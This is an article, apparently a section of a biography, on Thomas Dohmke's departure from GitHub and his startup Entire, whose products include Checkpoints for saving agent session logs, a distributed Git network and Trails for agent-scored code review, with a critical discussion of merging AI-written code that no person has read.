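Dohmke expected AI to make programmers more ambitious and more numerous. In an August 2025 blog post, he wrote that developers who already relied heavily on AI seldom mentioned saving time and talked instead about taking on bigger projects. His farewell post predicted "one billion developers enabled by billions of AI agents". *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper he co-wrote, reports that Copilot's effect on productivity grew the longer people used it. That finding is better evidence for greater ambition than for greater numbers, because an employer whose programmers get more done can start more projects or hire fewer people. Whether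 there will be a billion developers also depends on who counts as one. GitHub presented Spark, which builds small apps from a description in ordinary language, as a step towards that number, and its users don't need to know how to program. GitHub's total rose from 28 million developers in 2018 to more than 150 million in 2025, but it includes students and hobbyists, so it doesn't show whether AI will create more jobs for programmers.

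## Leaving GitHub and founding Entire, 2025 to 2026

On 11 August 2025 Dohmke told GitHub's employees that he was stepping down as chief executive. He explained in his farewell post on the GitHub blog that his "startup roots" were tugging at him and he wanted to be a founder again. He promised to stay through the end of 2025 to help with the transition. GitHub would continue as part of CoreAI, a Microsoft division for AI platforms and tools. Microsoft had announced CoreAI that January, under the former Meta executive Jay Parikh, according to IT Pro's *What Thomas Dohmke's departure means for GitHub*.

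### GitHub without a chief executive

Microsoft decided not to replace Dohmke directly. Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), citing internal memos, reported that Parikh had split up the job. Julia Liuson, Dohmke's boss, took over GitHub's revenue, engineering and support. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, would report to Asha Sharma, a vice president for Microsoft's AI platform.

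Some commentators thought the resignation reflected more than a founder's restlessness. TechRadar's *GitHub CEO resigns* asked whether it was the latest sign that Microsoft was absorbing GitHub, and Windows Central's *GitHub Just Got Assimilated* called it the end of GitHub as a separate company. The change in reporting lines was smaller than this coverage suggests. Liuson already reported to Parikh before the resignation (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so Microsoft was removing one layer from a chain that led to CoreAI.

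None of this explains why Dohmke left. He may have disliked where GitHub was heading, or Microsoft may just have used the vacancy to reorganise. He didn't complain about Microsoft in his message, and he founded a company, as he had said he would.

Liuson has since given up her post too. People Matters reported that she would stay until the end of June 2026 and then become an adviser to Parikh. In October 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, spoke to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* about the company's outages and its move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Later that month Parikh (2026) set out the company's vision in *GitHub Universe 2026*. Microsoft appears not to have named a new chief executive for GitHub.

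### Entire's founding and funding

Deutsche Telekom lists Dohmke as co-founder and chief executive of Entire, in Bellevue, Washington, from 2025. The founding therefore overlapped with the handover at GitHub, unless he left earlier than planned. He announced the company on 10 February 2026 in a blog post, *Hello Entire World*, along with $60 million in seed funding led by the venture capital firm Felicis.

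The other investors included M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Microsoft therefore has a stake, presumably small, in a company that now competes with GitHub.

Entire took outside money, which HockeyApp had never done. The round valued Entire at $300 million, according to *Ex-GitHub chief's Entire opens distributed Git network for the AI agent era* (Riley, 2026). If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought a fifth of the company.

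Entire's only product at the time was a free command-line tool for developers. In *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, the software developer Danjou recalls that he first thought the amount invested was insane, then realised he had been patching together his own solution to the same problem. He concluded that the investors were betting on a chance to rebuild developer tools for code written mostly by AI agents.

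Dohmke made roughly that case in his launch post. He compared agents to the moving assembly line, which forced carmakers to reorganise production, and argued that nobody could retrofit the existing way of developing software. He may have left GitHub partly for this reason if he already believed it in 2025, although by February he also had a new company to promote.

Entire (2026) reported in July that it had more than 40 employees in nine countries and planned to reach 60 by the end of the year. Dohmke joined Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board on 1 April 2026, for a term that lasts until the 2030 shareholders' meeting. The board appoints and oversees the company's executives but doesn't run the business. He is also a director of Spice AI, a Seattle company.

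### Checkpoints: keeping the conversation with the code

When a programmer works with a coding agent, their conversation contains much of the explanation for the code. They may try several approaches before one works. Git keeps the resulting code and a short message. Danjou observes that readers can't tell from the message whether the programmer asked for clearer code or for code that runs ten times faster, no matter how hard it is to read.

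Checkpoints, Entire's first product, saves that conversation. Once a developer has installed the tool and switched it on in a repository, it creates a record whenever the developer commits code that an agent has written, and links the record to that commit. The record contains the prompts, the full transcript, the files the agent touched, its tool calls (the commands and searches it ran), and the number of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) it used. Scarlett (2026), writing on Entire's site, adds that the tool marks which lines came from the agent and which the developer edited.

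When the developer pushes the commit to the shared repository, the tool pushes the record to a separate branch of the same repository, leaving the code unchanged. Anyone with a question about a line of code can later go from the commit to the conversation behind it. Entire made this easier in July with Entire Blame, named after a Git command that shows who last changed a line. Entire's version also shows the prompt and the decision behind the change.

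TechStackups tested Checkpoints by building a project from scratch with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. The tool captured the agent's reasoning well, and its attribution of lines to the human or the agent was straightforward. The reviewer found the rewind feature, which is supposed to return both the code and the agent's context to an earlier point, less simple than the documentation suggested. This was one person's trial on a new project, so it can't show how useful the records would be to a team two years later.

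Keeping the records in the repository also creates a privacy risk. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Entire öffnet Forge* that anyone who can read the repository can read every prompt and answer. If the repository is public, everyone can read them. Entire removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record, but describes this only as a safety net.

### A network of copies

On 8 July 2026, Entire opened a preview of its second product, a network of Git servers, with a waiting list. Every full copy of a Git repository contains the whole history, so no single server has to be the main one, but most developers send everything through a central service such as GitHub. Two days before the launch, Dohmke argued in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* that fleets of agents would overload such services, causing outages and limits on how often an agent could use them.

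The first version of the network copied an existing GitHub repository to servers in the United States, the European Union and Australia. The original stayed on GitHub, and agents read from the nearest copy. This reduced read traffic to GitHub but not write traffic, because changes still had to go to the original.

In one of Entire's tests, 200 simulated users in four European cities copied a single repository at a rate of about 570,000 copies an hour. In another, 128 simulated agents made 586 pushes a second. The first test lasted about three minutes and the second two, so Entire measured roughly 28,500 copies and 70,000 pushes. The copies were shallow, meaning they left out most of the history, and each push contained at most ten tiny files. The tests show that the servers can handle a short burst of small jobs, but not how they perform in a month of ordinary work.

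Dohmke was right about the load. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's total, according to Smith (2026) in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*. By late October, agents were starting 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *GitHub Universe*.

It is less clear whether a distributed network is the answer. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Source Control* that Anthropic faced the same pressure when merges into its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. It replaced Git there with a system in which a central server does more of the work. GitHub is changing its servers so that writes to different branches of a repository no longer wait for each other, which made writes three to four times faster in internal tests.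 A central service can evidently be rebuilt to handle much more traffic, so Entire can't count on GitHub staying slow.

### How a Trail works

On 26 October 2026 Entire opened a full code hosting platform, still as a preview but without the waiting list. Developers can now keep their repositories on Entire, choosing a main region and others for copies. Kelly (2026) reported in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative* that Entire claims pushes are up to 89 times faster than on GitHub and six times faster than on Origin, a rival platform from the coding company Cursor. Entire has published the test program so others can check the claim, but so far the only results are from Entire.

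Entire's larger change is to code review. According to Cornelißen's summary, Dohmke complains that coding agents and reviewing agents fill pull requests with comments to each other, so the person deciding whether to merge finds a long log that only agents read. Entire replaces the pull request with what it calls a Trail, which puts assessments at the top.

A Trail starts when a person or an agent pushes a change. Several review agents then examine the change independently, each giving a score with reasons and listing specific problems by severity. They repeat the review after the next push, and the page shows the latest scores with those from the five previous runs, so the developer can see whether the scores have settled.

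The repository's owners can set gates, which are conditions for merging. A gate can require that the automated tests pass, that a person approves, or that somebody has fixed each reported problem or given a reason for dismissing it. The review agents use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and run on temporary computers in the cloud.

Entire uses three scores in many of its own repositories: Security, Slop (slang for careless AI output) and Human Review Required. The following example is invented, including its scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more concern.

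Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices. The agent writes 300 lines and pushes them. The Security score is 85, because the download link contains the invoice number and the code never checks whose invoice it is, so a customer could change one digit and get a stranger's invoice. The Slop score is 40, because the agent wrote a new function for formatting dates when the shop already had one. The Human Review Required score is 90, because the change controls access to personal data.

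The coding agent adds the missing check, deletes the extra function and pushes again. Security falls to 10 and Slop to 5, but Human Review Required falls only to 70, since the code still controls who sees what. The shop's gate requires one human approval. A developer reads the dozen lines that check the customer's identity, skips most of the other 288, and merges.

Hosting and Trails are free during the preview, but after using up a $100 starting credit, customers pay for the tokens that the review agents use. The shop in the example has paid for six reviews of one fairly small change. The bill grows with the number of reviewers and the number of pushes, and agents push often. Futurum Group's *Selling Agent Provenance to the CIO* reports that Entire plans free and commercial versions after the preview but has not disclosed prices.

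### Whether session logs are the most important artifact

Dohmke explained the thinking behind these products in his post of 6 July. He argued that as agents make code abundant, the reasons for it become more valuable than they were when people wrote it slowly. Logs of agents' sessions preserve those reasons, so he called them "now the most important artifact in software development". Other agents can use the logs to avoid repeating mistakes, and people can use them to check what somebody wanted, which should make reviews faster.

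Two days later, in the press release for the network, he called them the second most important. He didn't name the first there, but it is presumably the code. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because if the code lets a customer download someone else's invoice, even an excellent record of the conversation won't prevent it.

Danjou agrees that context matters but doubts that agents or people will keep reading the logs. An agent that works alone can work out the reasons again from the code, and a person who never touched the code may not care which prompt produced which line. But he also thinks a record could become essential because no person was involved. That seems more likely for software that an auditor or an accident investigator may have to examine than for a small internal tool, where probably nobody will open the log.

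There is also no evidence yet that session logs improve reviews. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the software engineering researchers Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about alternatives to pull requests, including Entire's. Twenty-two described the loss of prompts and decisions as a problem, but none included a test of whether session logs help reviewers find defects. A long log could slow a reviewer down. Treude and Baltes plan to compare reviewers who get only the code changes with others who also get the prompt, a short summary or the full log.

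### Merging code nobody has read

Bishop (2026) reported in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents* that, according to Entire, its scores let developers merge a change without reading every line. The obvious objection is that people will merge code nobody has read.

Using several reviewers doesn't necessarily make this safe. Each gives its own score, but agents built on the same few models may overlook the same faults. Treude and Baltes faced this problem in their own study, where two AI models classified the documents. They warn that agreement between the models can't prove a classification is right, since both could make the same error.

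The reviewers may also all check the wrong thing. In *Posts tagged "pr-reviews"*, an engineer at the software testing company mabl describes a change of about 550 lines whose only effect on the product was one line in a log. Comments from six AI reviewers led to safer code and better names, but none addressed whether the change should exist. Each comment had to be attached to a particular line, and that question concerned the whole change. In the invoice example, suppose the shop's accountants often correct invoices during the first week. Customers shouldn't be able to download an invoice until that week is over, but a reviewer couldn't learn this from the code.

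Voss argues that reviewing a colleague's code meant reconstructing their train of thought, because people's mistakes show where their attention ran out. A vague variable name, for instance, suggested that its author wasn't sure what it held. Agents' code may lack these clues, which is a reason to worry about it even when somebody reads it.

Entire's answer is to have people read what matters instead of everything. The Human Review Required score is meant to direct them to it, the reasons given for a score let them question it, and a gate can stop a merge until somebody approves. Dohmke also wrote in July that developers would need "deeper engineering judgment than ever before". Without such a system, people do not always read code carefully. Treude and Baltes cite the analytics company Faros AI, which found 31.3 per cent more pull requests merged without any review in organisations' periods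 of highest AI use than in their lowest.

I think this answer works for changes that the scores correctly mark as risky.

It is weakest when Human Review Required is wrongly low, because an agent produces that score too, and a low score means that people aren't expected to look. Owners can guard against this by requiring human approval for every change, but they then give up some of the speed that Trails offers, and an approval doesn't prove that anybody read the code.

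Entire has published no figures for how many people use Trails or how many faults the review agents miss, and no independent trial seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its rival Zed, which makes a code editor, reported that 33 people had committed 570 changes through its own replacement for pull requests by mid-September, though only in that product's own repository.

Open-source projects may be the hardest to win over, since they use pull requests to receive changes from strangers. In a review that ended on 6 October, before Trails opened, Treude and Baltes found only two proposals for doing this another way, and neither was in use. Zed still accepts pull requests on GitHub for its editor because the contributors are there. Entire lets a Trail run on top of an ordinary pull request in a repository copied from GitHub, so a project can try the new kind of review without asking its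 contributors to move.
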